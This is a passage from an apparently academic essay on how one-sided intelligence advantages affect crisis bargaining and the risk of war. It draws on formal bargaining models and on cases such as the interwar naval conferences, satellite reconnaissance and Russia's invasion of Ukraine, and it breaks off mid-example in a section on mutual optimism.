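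This suggests that 60% was not Japan's true reservation point. The decoded telegrams showed the lowest figure the Japanese government had authorised. If Hughes had insisted on 55%, the government would have had to decide again, and it might have accepted, given what a building race would have cost Japan. Ferris thinks the Americans knew enough to support a much tougher stance. They used their knowledge to hold on to terms they already considered fair, not to find the worst terms Japan would take.

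The codebreakers' effect therefore depends on what Hughes would have done without them. If he would have held out for 60% anyway, they only reassured him. If he would have settled for 65% to save the conference, they lowered Japan's limit by 5% of the American fleet's strength. Ferris accepts that the result might have been the same without the intelligence, but still considers it fundamental to how the result came about, because the Americans learned from it that they only had to wait.

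The American edge also depended on geography. Britain's Government Code and Cypher School was better at codebreaking than Yardley's agency and could read the main Japanese codes, but Tokyo's key instructions to its delegation did not go through the cables that Britain could tap. The Americans, as hosts, could intercept them. Hughes's surprise opening also helped, because it forced the Japanese to rethink their policy during the conference by telegraph, and the Americans could follow the discussion.

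### Britain at the London Naval Conference of 1930

Eight years later, Britain had the advantage when the powers met in London to extend the ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Webster, in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, counts 397 messages in the special file that British codebreakers kept on the conference. The codebreakers read nearly all of the Japanese traffic, part of the American, and less of the French and Italian, since those two delegations often sent their papers by courier. No other government could do anything similar, and the United States had closed Yardley's office a few months before.

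Knowing what a rival will accept does not guarantee a deal. Britain read American and Japanese messages during the 1927 Geneva naval conference, but the conference still collapsed. The British wanted cruiser limits at a level no American government was prepared to pay for, and knowing this did not bring the two sides closer.

In 1930, Japan again demanded 70%, above all in heavy cruisers, and the Americans again offered 60%. By Ferris's account, the Japanese delegates avoided stating their own position. They waited for others to make offers and then tried to improve on them. This could have hidden from the British what Japan would accept, but the delegates reported each conversation to Tokyo, and the British read in those reports which terms the delegates thought acceptable. The British also read that politicians in Tokyo had promised to make the admirals accept the best deal the civilian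 delegates could get.

Robert Craigie, the main British negotiator, used this intelligence to design a compromise. The United States would have the right to 18 heavy cruisers but would not start building three of them until the treaty was about to expire. Japan would nominally have 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers, but nearly 70% in practice while the treaty lasted. Craigie privately suggested the plan to the Japanese as a fallback, then followed their reactions in their telegrams. The Americans never suspected where the idea had come from. On 13 March the American and Japanese negotiators agreed on a package built around it, which also gave Japan as many submarines as the United States. Across the lighter classes of ship, Japan ended up with 69.75%. Ferris thinks Craigie might have managed this without the codebreakers, but that it would have been much harder.

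In the bargaining model, an informed leader uses what it knows to take everything above the rival's reservation point. Craigie acted more like a mediator than a state making an ultimatum. He used what he knew mainly to find terms that both Japan and the United States would accept, though he also secured the cruiser limits that Britain wanted.

Britain did not even use all of its leverage. The decoded telegrams showed that the Japanese government was extremely nervous about its finances and had twice told its delegates to avoid any discussion that might involve them. Japan was renegotiating large loans in London at the time. British ministers and officials only hinted at the subject, because the Treasury and the Bank of England wanted Japan to join the gold standard, an open threat would have angered the Japanese government, and the British regarded 5-5-3 as a legitimate ratio and did not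 want to push Japan below it. A leader with several interests at stake with the same rival may therefore not want everything it could get.

The codebreakers' work was also less complete than the number of messages makes it seem. On 8 February the Japanese navy ministry telegraphed its officers in London that, if Britain and America conceded nothing, it would be best to steer the talks towards failure. The navy used a stronger cipher than the diplomats did, and the British took five weeks to break this message, reading it on 14 March, the day after the compromise. They took five days to break the diplomats' telegram recommending the deal.

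Even a message that the British read in full could mislead them. In a commentary published with Webster's documents, Peter Mauch points out that Rear Admiral Hori Teikichi, who wrote the February telegram, was a well-known supporter of naval limits. Mauch argues that the telegram's tone was hard because moderates like Hori needed concessions from the other side to overrule the hardliners at home. A British reader who took the telegram as the navy's final position would have thought Japan less willing to settle than it was.

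The telegram alarmed the British, as did signs that a French diplomat in Tokyo was encouraging Japan to resist. Together with the Americans, they pressed the Japanese foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, to get the compromise approved quickly. Shidehara already supported it and was working to persuade the cabinet. Ferris concludes that the pressure only irritated the people on Britain's side. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, apologised for it to the head of the Japanese delegation, and the Japanese press found out.

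The telegrams omitted some facts, such as the true weight of Japan's modern heavy cruisers. These ships were about a third heavier than the Japanese navy had declared, through either cheating or inexperienced design. Neither the British nor the Japanese civilians whose messages they were reading knew this. Measured by the ships' true weight, Japan had about 76% of the American and British strength in the lighter classes, more than the 70% it had asked for.

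The one-sided advantage also did harm later. In 1931 Yardley published a book that revealed how the Americans had read Japan's telegrams at the Washington conference. Ferris argues that this disclosure, together with the foreign pressure in 1930, discredited both treaties in Japan and the liberal politicians who had signed them, and helped lead the country to the Pacific War. The ultimatum game ends when a rival accepts its reservation point, but Japan had another ten years to reconsider the bargains, knowing how the other side had obtained them.

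## Why better but imperfect intelligence can raise the risk of war

A leader that knows exactly what its rival will accept never has to fight. But better intelligence can raise the risk of war if it is still imperfect, and the two-type example shows why.

Suppose again that the chance of a high-cost rival is 0.3, so an uninformed leader demands 0.65 and there is no war. Suppose also that the leader then gains a source that identifies the rival's type correctly 80% of the time. If the source reports a low-cost rival, the leader still demands 0.65. If it reports a high-cost rival, the report is true with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. This is above the threshold of 3/7, so the leader demands 0.85. In 14% of all cases, the source mistakes a low-cost rival for a high-cost one, and the higher demand leads to war.

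The source is worth using because it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.65 to 0.677, despite the wars it causes. If the source were right only 60% of the time, the risk of war would be lower, because the leader would ignore it and keep demanding 0.65. The risk is highest, at about 25%, when the source is right 64% of the time, which is just accurate enough for the leader to act on. If the chance of a high-cost rival were 0.5 instead, the leader would gamble on a larger demand even without the source, and a source that is right 80% of the time would cut the risk of war from 50% to 10%.

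### A single report about the chance of victory

In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) studies a leader who is unsure of p, the leader's chance of winning a war. The rival knows p, and both sides know the costs. At first the leader considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let each side's cost be 0.10, for a combined cost of 0.20.

The rival accepts a demand x if p is at least x − 0.10. The leader's best demand is 0.90, which the rival refuses whenever p is below 0.80, so the risk of war is 0.80. If the leader asked for 0.01 more, it would gain 0.01 in the 20% of cases where the rival still accepted, or 0.002 on average. It would also turn a settlement into a war in another 1% of cases and lose the surplus of 0.20 each time, also 0.002 on average. At any lower demand, the gain from asking for more exceeds the loss, so the leader raises its demand to 0.90.

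The leader then receives one report, either good or bad. The report is good with probability p, so a leader who is likely to win is also likely to get a good report. Fey is mainly interested in skirmishes, but the report could also come from spies or from watching someone else's war.

The leader revises its belief by Bayes' rule. The probability density of p, which was 1 everywhere, becomes 2(1 − p) after bad news and 2p after good news. The leader's average estimate of p moves from 1/2 to 1/3 after bad news and to 2/3 after good news. Either way, the leader becomes less uncertain, as the variance of its belief falls by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

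The new demand depends on a cutoff t, the value of p below which the rival refuses. The best cutoff balances the chance that the rival accepts against the density at t multiplied by the combined cost:

After bad news, (1 − t)² = 0.20 × 2(1 − t), so t = 0.60.

After good news, 1 − t² = 0.20 × 2t, so t ≈ 0.82.

The demand is always 0.10 above the cutoff. War occurs if p is below the cutoff, and the probability of this is 1 − 0.40² = 0.84 after bad news and 0.82² ≈ 0.67 after good news.

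| | No report | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's demand | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Risk of war | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Risk if the leader still demanded 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Good and bad news are equally likely beforehand, so the average risk of war falls from 0.80 to about 0.76. When the news is bad, though, the leader knows more and asks for less but still faces a higher risk than it did at the start. It would have to cut its demand to about 0.65 to hold the risk at 0.80, and war does too little damage in this example to make that cut worthwhile.

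Fey shows that bad news raises the risk of war whenever the combined cost of war is below a quarter of the prize. Good news raises the risk instead if the combined cost is above three quarters of the prize and the leader's own cost is at least a quarter of it.

But the risk after a report differs from the report's effect on that risk, because bad news is a sign that the rival is strong, and a strong rival was always more likely to refuse. If the leader had ignored the bad news and still demanded 0.90, the risk would have been 0.96, so lowering the demand prevented some wars. The report causes wars only after good news, when the leader raises its demand from 0.90 to 0.92 and the risk rises from 0.64 to 0.67. With one report and a combined cost below half the prize, the report always prevents more wars than it causes.

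The risks are also far higher than in almost any real dispute, because they come from combining a war that would do little harm with a leader that has no idea whether it would win.

### From one report to many

More reports do not quickly remove the problem. Suppose the combined cost of war is 0.10, split equally, and the leader gets five reports, all bad. Its demand falls from 0.95 with no reports to 0.45, but the risk of war rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The chance of getting five bad reports is as high as one in six because all five depend on the same p.

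Fey proves that, for any number of reports, if war costs are low enough, the risk of war ends up higher than it was before the reports unless every one is good. With nine reports, the risk would be higher 90% of the time. He also proves that if the costs stay fixed as reports accumulate, the risk eventually goes to zero. The results are consistent because the first lets the costs shrink as the number of reports grows. For twenty bad reports in a row to raise the risk, the combined cost would have to be below about 4% of the prize. The increase in risk therefore matters most when a leader has only a few reports and expects low war costs.

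Fey also considers a rival that can settle before the report arrives. In this model every type of rival waits, because the leader understands that only the weakest would settle early and asks them for too much. In Daley and Green's model, by contrast, the owner of a poor invention may take an early deal when conclusive news could reveal its quality.

### Why an earlier model gave a more reassuring answer

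Reed (2003) also uses an ultimatum game in *Information, Power, and War*, and argues that conflict is more likely when states are nearly equal in power because they then know least about each other's reservation points. In Reed's model, less uncertainty always means less war. His model differs in that it reduces the variance of the challenger's belief while holding its average fixed.

If the leader's belief in Fey's example stayed uniform and centred on 1/2, but its variance fell to what it is after one report, the risk of war would be about 0.76, and there would be no bad-news case in which it rose. Intelligence seldom works like this, because an informative report about the rival usually also shifts the leader's estimate. The leader then changes its demand, and the shape of its new belief determines how much risk it is willing to take.

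A report can even tell the leader something true about its prospects and leave it less certain which rival it faces. In another of Fey's examples, a leader would win four times in five against a weak rival and three times in five against a strong one. The leader is 75% sure that its rival is weak, and an unfavorable report lowers that confidence to 60%.

Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, suggests that Reed's method suits comparisons between crises that differ in how much states know about each other. Finding out how better intelligence would affect a given crisis requires working out how the leader would respond to every report they might receive. In one chapter, Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen do this for a rival whose cost of war is low, medium or high, and find that even the average risk of war can rise as an intelligence source improves.

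For example, suppose the rival's cost is 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25 with equal probability, and the leader again has p = 0.6 and a cost of 0.10. Without a source, the leader demands 0.75 and fights every low-cost rival, so the risk of war is 33%. If a source names the right cost 55% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong costs, the risk falls to 15%. But if the source is right 60% of the time, the risk is 20%, because the leader now trusts a report of high cost enough to demand 0.85, and so also fights medium-cost rivals wrongly reported as high-cost. The risk doesn't return to 15% until the source is right 70% of the time.

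A better intelligence source is wrong less often, but a leader is also more confident in it when it is wrong. This is a danger even when nobody is deceiving the source, and a rival that can feed it false information adds another.

### Whether a state would buy intelligence that makes war more likely

In Fey's model, the leader receives intelligence reports without requesting them. In *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), Arena and Wolford have the uninformed state choose how much to invest in weapons and in intelligence. As Fey describes the model, more spending on intelligence buys a more accurate signal of the opponent's strength, and the state may rationally choose a level of spending at which some signals lead to a higher risk of war than it would have faced with no intelligence.

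In the opening example, the 80% source adds 0.027 to the leader's expected payoff. Suppose the same money would buy weapons that raised p from 0.60 to 0.62, and that the rival could see them. Every type of rival would then accept a demand 0.02 higher, so the leader would gain 0.02 with no risk of war. The source is worth more, so the leader buys it and accepts a 14% chance of war that it could have avoided by arming.

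Some states may prefer not to learn about their opponents. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, argues that states fail to gather such information under broad conditions, and examines the Iraq War as a case of wilful ignorance. If that is right, a government that can collect intelligence may still not do so before it makes its demands.

The rival may not know its own strength either. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026), the rival, which receives the offer, can pay to find out, for example through a secret exercise or weapons test. If this is very expensive, the rival never does it, both sides are equally ignorant and there is no war. War is most likely when the cost is moderate, even though the rival learns its strength less often than it would at a low cost. At a moderate cost, the leader cannot tell whether the rival has learned its strength,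 and may make an offer that suits an informed rival but that an uninformed one rejects.

### What the data on uncertainty show

The evidence is hard to interpret if, as these models suggest, information prevents war in some conditions and causes it in others. A study that looks for an average effect may then find none, or may find different effects in different samples. Fey notes that a 2008 statistical study of battles by Ramsay found little support for the idea that fighting ends wars by revealing information.

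Uncertainty is also difficult to measure. *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations* (Kaplow and Gartzke 2021) derives measures from publicly available estimates of countries' military capabilities and uses them to study why some countries' strength is harder to assess than others'. It does not test whether uncertainty leads to war. A 2014 paper by Kaplow and Gartzke did, and Fey reports that it found preliminary support for the view that less uncertainty means less conflict. However, published estimates are only a rough guide to what a government with secret sources knows.

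Gibilisco and colleagues also note that states partly choose how much they know. A government may try harder to learn about its strength when war already looks likely, or when it looks unlikely, and either habit would distort the correlation between information and war. They cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century, in which uncertainty about cannons at first fuelled conflict and battlefield demonstrations later reduced it. That fits the traditional view, but a public demonstration informs everyone at once, so it does not give one side an advantage.

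### Satellites as a test

Reconnaissance satellites come closer to the case of a leading state that can see its rival. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that countries with satellites get into fewer high-casualty disputes. This held whether the potential aggressor or its target had the satellites. The effect was especially strong when both had them, so these pairs were more peaceful than pairs where only one side had satellites.

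According to the researchers' own article for the Lowy Institute, the finding holds after allowing for factors such as military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Even so, countries did not acquire satellites at random. The first states to operate them, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had large nuclear arsenals, which gave other countries a separate reason to avoid a major war with them.

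Satellites might reduce conflict by informing the two sides' bargaining or by making surprise attacks harder. In the Lowy article, Early and Gartzke mainly emphasize surprise. An attacker that knows it is being watched cannot count on catching its victim unprepared, the way Japan caught the United States at Pearl Harbor, and may turn to diplomacy instead. This would reduce war even if satellite images never helped either side choose a better demand.

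Surprise cannot easily explain the whole result, however. If satellites worked only by giving warning, they should matter when the target has them but not when the aggressor does. Early and Gartzke's explanation for the aggressor's side is that the target knows a state with satellites would fight more effectively and can do little about it, so it makes concessions. In the model's terms, satellites raise the aggressor's p. Because the rival knows this, the bargaining range moves without any new misunderstanding. A leader with satellites would get better terms, and its more accurate estimate of the rival's reservation point would contribute little to peace.

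This reasoning is less reassuring about other kinds of intelligence. Early and Gartzke point out that a state whose spy finds a weakness in an enemy's defences cannot use it as leverage, because the enemy would repair it once it heard the threat. The state is therefore tempted to save the secret for an attack. Intercepted messages and stolen files are more like the spy's secret than like satellite images, so evidence that satellites have kept the peace should not be taken as evidence that a secret information advantage would.

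Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a hard test of the argument. In January 2022, with Russian troops massing on the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites had deprived Russia of the chance of strategic surprise, and that the size of the invasion it would now need might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also wrote that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. Russia used the visible threat of an attack to make demands of NATO, and many observers suspected a bluff. After the invasion, the two wrote for 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. The loss of surprise did not stop this attack, though one war cannot overturn a pattern across sixty years of disputes.

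## Knowing a rival's capabilities and knowing its resolve

The bargaining model distinguishes a rival's capabilities, such as the Russian forces that satellites photographed around Ukraine, from its resolve, such as the risks Russia would run to get its way. Capabilities affect p, the leader's chance of winning, and so change the value of war to both sides, while resolve affects only cB, the rival's cost of fighting, and so changes that value only for the rival.

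The table shows the difference. The leader's cost is always 0.10. In the first two rows, both sides know that p is 0.6 and the rival hides its cost. In the last two, both know that the rival's cost is 0.05 and the rival hides its strength.

| Type of rival | War is worth, to the leader | War is worth, to the rival | Bargaining range (leader's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute (cost 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
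| Irresolute (cost 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Strong (p = 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| Weak (p = 0.8) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 to 0.85 |

When the rival hides its cost of fighting, the two ranges overlap, and a settlement at 0.60 is better than war for the leader and for either type of rival, but the ranges don't overlap when the rival hides its strength.

### Why hidden strength is harder to settle

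Most of the results so far depend on the ultimatum game. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove results that hold for any bargaining procedure, including long negotiations, mediation and arbitration, as long as either state can always fight instead of accepting a deal. They rely on the revelation principle, a theorem that any outcome of any procedure could also come from a simpler one in which each state reports its private information and has no reason to lie. To prove that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is therefore enough to show that none of these simpler ones can.

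When only costs are hidden, there is always a procedure that avoids war. An arbitrator could offer the leader a share equal to p, which is 0.60 here, and leave the rival 0.40. War would bring each side the same share on average, minus its costs, so both would accept this split whatever their costs are.

However, a resolute state gets no reward for its resolve, because irresolute types could copy it, as in Fey and Kenkel's argument. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the costs of war can be as low as zero, every procedure that always keeps the peace must give one side p and the other 1 − p on average. A resolute state can do better than an irresolute one only under a procedure that sometimes ends in war. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) finds that peaceful procedures must also ignore private information when rulers suffer politically at home for backing down.

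When the leader doesn't know how strong its rival is, it can be impossible to guarantee peace. If the strong and weak rivals in the table are equally likely, war is worth 0.50 to the leader on average. A strong rival will not settle for less than 0.55, and a weak one could claim to be strong, so a procedure that always avoids war would have to give either type at least 0.55. That would leave the leader at most 0.45, so it would rather fight for an average of 0.50.

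When only the rival's strength is hidden, some procedure can guarantee peace if the combined cost of war is at least as large as the gap between the leader's average estimate of p and the value of p against the strongest possible rival. Here the gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the combined cost of 0.15 is too small by 0.05. If the rival's cost were 0.15 instead of 0.05, any settlement between 0.50 and 0.55 would keep the peace. An outside power could also cover the shortfall by adding 0.05 to what the two sides have to divide. In the earlier example from Fey's *Learning to Fight*, where every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the gap was 0.50 and the combined cost was 0.20, so no mediator could have guaranteed peace there either.

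Uncertainty about costs is therefore less dangerous, but only if the two sides use a suitable procedure. A leader that can issue an ultimatum has little reason to agree to such a procedure. If the rival's cost is equally likely to be high or low, the leader prefers to make its risky demand, even though this leads to war half the time, because it expects 0.675 from the demand and only 0.60 from the arbitrator.

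Learning the rival's strength therefore removes the uncertainty that can prevent any bargaining procedure from guaranteeing peace, provided the rival also knows the strength of the side with better intelligence, but uncertainty about resolve remains.

Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

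### What intelligence services look at

Armies are hard to hide because they live in garrisons, have to exercise and usually deploy in large numbers. A government's willingness to fight leaves fewer traces. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub builds on this difference a theory of crisis advice in which military attributes are easier to assess than political ones, and government departments specialise in one or the other.

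*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions, and how the Carter and second-term Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents. In all three cases, intelligence organisations inferred intentions largely from counts of weapons and troops, which they had the expertise to track.

The British chiefs of staff, for example, expected Germany to avoid a war with Britain until its forces were ready, which in April 1938 they estimated would not be before January 1942. By November, the British military attaché in Berlin thought Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939, as it did. Even perfect estimates of German strength could have given the wrong date, because they could not show whether Hitler would wait until his army was ready.

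American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections. More data on missiles would not have fixed this, because the projections already rested on an assumption about intentions.

Presidents and ministers gave more weight to personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain relied partly on Hitler's private assurances, and meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped to change Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled having to allow that the president might understand Leonid Brezhnev better than the analysts did, because Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not. Yarhi-Milo calls this way of judging intentions extremely risky, but does not try to establish whose judgements were correct, so the study does not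 show whether leaders or intelligence analysts judge resolve better.

### Whether stolen plans close the gap

Intelligence can reveal intentions once a rival's leaders have decided on them. According to a Taipei Times (2026) account based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, Washington and London had detailed and accurate knowledge of Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. But the CIA and MI6 took a swift Russian victory for granted.

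American agencies overestimated the Russian army and underestimated Ukraine. PBS's *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* reports that they could not tell whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would lead the resistance or flee while his government collapsed. General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, doubted that the Ukrainians would fight. The Independent reports that he later told senators this was "a bad assessment on my part".

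American officials would have learned little by asking Ukraine's government whether it would fight, even though the country was friendly, because a government that was going to flee would also have promised to fight. An intercepted message could not have settled the question either, because Zelenskyy and many others would face the choice only after the first strikes. A rival's resolve late in a long war may even depend on who is still in office.

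The agencies had made the opposite error the year before, when they thought the Afghan government could hold out against the Taliban for months after the American withdrawal. It collapsed much sooner, so they could not have corrected their forecasts simply by assuming that everyone fights harder than expected.

Will to fight also makes capabilities and resolve hard to separate, because it affects both. If a rival's soldiers are more determined than the leader thinks, the rival is harder to beat. If its government and public are more determined too, its cost of war is also lower than the leader thinks. These two errors add up because they have the same cause. Suppose the leader believes that p is 0.6 and cB is 0.15, but the true values are 0.5 and 0.05. The leader then thinks the rival will concede up to 0.75, when it will concede only 0.55. The leader demands 0.75 and gets a war worth 0.40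 to it, when it expected either a settlement or, at worst, a war worth 0.50.

### Simulated rivals

Another approach is to model the people who will decide. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a tool that lets CIA analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It helps with the older work of profiling leaders from public and secret information. The officials quoted praise how quickly the agency built it, but offer no evidence that the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

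Tests of language models in simulated crises give some reason for caution. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions chosen by six models and by human participants in four scenarios based on real crises. The models' choices were similar to people's in the first round but diverged in later rounds. The models' explanations stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk, and contained little adversarial reasoning.

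If a simulated rival had the same habits, it could look more willing to give way than the real one. A leader who relied on it might mistake a low-cost rival for a high-cost one, demand 0.85 instead of 0.65, and end up at war. But the human participants were not heads of government in a real crisis, so the test cannot show how large this error would be.

### Seeing every weapon and misjudging resolve

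Suppose the leader can see all the rival's forces and knows that p is exactly 0.6. The leader estimates the rival's cost of war at 0.15 and demands 0.75, which the rival would accept if the estimate were right. But the true cost is 0.14. The rival expects 0.26 from war and would keep only 0.25 under the deal, so it fights. The leader gets 0.50 on average instead of the 0.74 it could have had.

If the true cost were 0.16, the rival would accept and the leader would lose only 0.01. The leader therefore loses 24 times as much by overestimating the rival's cost by 0.01 as by underestimating it by the same amount. Knowing p perfectly does not prevent these losses, because the rival's limit is p + cB and an error in either term changes the leader's estimate of it.

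A leader that knows how uncertain its estimate is can adjust its demand. Say the rival's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20. The leader's best demand is 0.70, which the rival accepts whatever its cost. If the leader treats 0.15 as exact, it demands 0.75, fights half the time and gets 0.625 on average. With a central estimate of 0.15, the leader should knowingly risk war only if the estimate could be off by more than about 0.083, a third of the expected surplus.

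The danger is that a state will mistake an accurate count of a rival's weapons for good knowledge of the rival. Schub, in *Wars of Ignorance*, argues that presidents make a similar mistake when they sideline their diplomats. Without advice on an adversary's resolve and domestic unity, they become overconfident. The book draws on declassified documents from dozens of crises, and on cases that include the Bay of Pigs and the Iraq War. In Schub's account, diplomats help to keep the peace because of what they know, not because they are doves. An information edge built mostly on sensors could also make leaders overconfident if it drew their attention away from the rival's politics.

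### Nuclear crises as contests of resolve

Between nuclear powers, resolve matters most because both would lose a full war. In the model, war would do so much damage that each would rather give up the whole prize than fight. The bargaining range then covers every possible division, so it does not show which side will give way.

The same costs make a deliberate nuclear attack hard to threaten credibly. As *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) points out, even limited use of nuclear weapons could escalate until it destroyed the state that made the threat. A state can instead let a crisis continue while the risk of losing control grows, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance." The side that will accept less risk backs down first.

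Resolve here means the greatest risk of disaster a state would accept rather than back down. Suppose disaster is worth 0 to the state, backing down 1, and prevailing 1 plus some benefit b. If the state were certain that its opponent was about to give way, it would accept a risk of up to b/(1 + b), which is 20% when b is 0.25 and 50% when b is 1. A rival cannot tell which figure applies from satellite images of the state's missile silos.

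Military strength still plays some part. Powell notes that standard accounts of nuclear brinkmanship give the military balance almost no role, largely by assumption. In his own model, a challenger can use more force, but doing so also raises the risk of disaster. The more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender, the less force the challenger uses. In *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) likewise treats conventional forces as affecting both the balance of power and the risk of nuclear war.

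*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional success. The state needs an operation that would work without escalating further than it wants. Good intelligence on the rival's forces would help it plan that operation. But whether the rival would respond with nuclear weapons is again a question of resolve, and knowing more about its tanks and aircraft wouldn't answer it.

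### Better information in a contest of risk

A state may also be unsure of its own resolve, because it doesn't know what winning would be worth. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study what happens when states learn more about the value of winning. In their model, two states enter a confrontation, and each decides how far to let it escalate before conceding. If disaster strikes before either concedes, both get nothing. Each state has a private estimate of its own benefit from winning, and the two states' benefits are unrelated.

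When the two states start out alike and both improve their estimates equally, disaster becomes less likely. Suppose each state's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, where conceding is worth 1. One of them concedes before disaster in 28.6% of cases if neither knows more than that, and in 53.3% if each knows its own benefit exactly.

The reason is that the confrontation ends as soon as either side concedes. A state that learns it has little to gain gives up sooner, and one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer, but the earlier concessions matter more. Neither state becomes more cautious on average, since the total risk each plans to accept before conceding, averaged over its possible benefits, does not change.

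Higher stakes work the other way. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, a shift towards larger benefits lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 87% to 81% and leaves both states worse off on average. Measures that slow the build-up of danger make no difference to this chance in the model, because states respond by escalating further. (Hotlines and early warning may still help in ways the model leaves out.)

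These results bear most directly on a government that uses AI to work out what a disputed island or strait would be worth to it after the costs of taking and holding it. They do not support the case for reading a rival's secrets, because nobody in the model learns anything new about the opponent. They also do not cover disputes over something whose value is uncertain to both sides in the same way, such as a gas field of unknown size.

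If only one state learns more, the effect depends on how well informed each state was at the start. When the two start equally well informed, a small improvement for one makes disaster less likely, by half as much as the same improvement for both, but when they start unequally informed, it can make disaster more likely. In one example, both benefits lie between 0 and 1. One state knows its own benefit exactly, while the other's estimates all cluster around 0.5. The poorly informed state concedes almost at once against most opponents, and the two avoid disaster more than 99.99% of the time. A small improvement in that state's estimates then raises the risk, because avoiding disaster depended on how quickly it conceded.

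## Mutual optimism when only one side forecasts accurately

A state may know its rival's forces and resolve and still face a rival that misjudges how a war would go. The historian Geoffrey Blainey saw such misjudgements as the usual cause of war. In *The Causes of War*, he argued that governments fight when "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" keep them from settling a crisis. Each expects to gain more by fighting than the other will concede. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. It can occur even when only one side thinks it will probably win. If one state puts its chance of winning at 45% and the other puts its own at 70%, the estimates add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong.

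Blainey's account is easy to accept if governments are stubborn or biased, but it is harder to see why rational governments would both stay optimistic when each can see that the other is ready to fight.

### Whether rational states can both stay optimistic

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to war, and illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. The higher number wins a point from the other player, but they play only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to play. A 4 wins more often than it loses against a random roll, but Bob reasons the same way and agrees only with a 4 or higher, so Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She should therefore hold out for a 5. Bob should too, so a 5 can also only tie or lose. Even a 6 could only tie with another 6, and both players would pay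 the fee for nothing, so they never play, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove that rational states with private reports about their armies never go to war through mutual optimism if three premises hold. First, the states start from the same beliefs and differ only because they have received different information. Second, either state can avoid war by agreeing to negotiate. Third, the terms of the settlement do not depend on how the states behaved in the crisis. A state that sees its opponent willing to fight should conclude that it has overrated itself or underrated the opponent. The result still holds with some irrationality, such as leaders who ignore bad news.

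In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reject the second and third premises. Suppose war is worth 1/4 to each state, and the settlement gives one state 4/5 and the other 1/5. The state with 1/5 would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its opponent can impose the settlement just by choosing to negotiate. The rules alone prevent war, even if both states know everything, so optimism is irrelevant. In a real crisis, a state that wants peace has to offer terms the other side prefers to war. If it could stop any attack by asking for more talks, it would never have to concede anything.

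Slantchev and Tarar find mutual optimism in the ultimatum game itself. In their version, war happens when the state making the proposal is confident enough to risk a low offer and its opponent turns out to be strong.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that this argument uses "optimism" in two senses, because one state is optimistic about winning and the other about having its offer accepted. Only one state is uncertain about anything, so in Fey and Ramsay's view the optimism can only be unilateral. They also defend their 2007 premises as a thought experiment designed to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, not to describe real crises.

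By this point the dispute was largely about what to call the cause, since Fey and Ramsay accept that war can occur when either state is free to start one. The name matters less to a leader with an information edge than the fact that optimism on one side can be enough for war. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) assume that the peaceful terms are fixed and that neither state chooses at random. They prove that, under these assumptions, there is some risk of war whenever either state could receive information that makes fighting look better than settling.

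### When one side learns everything

Two optimistic states may keep the peace, but Fey and Ramsay find that fully informing one of them must then lead to war. One of their examples can show why. A new weapon has appeared, as poison gas did in the First World War. Each state is equally likely to have the weapon, only a defence against it, or neither, and knows only which of these it has itself. A state with the weapon beats an opponent with neither 90% of the time, but beats one with only the defence 30% of the time. In any other war, each side has an even chance of winning. Peace gives each state half the prize, and each loses, say, 0.05 by fighting.

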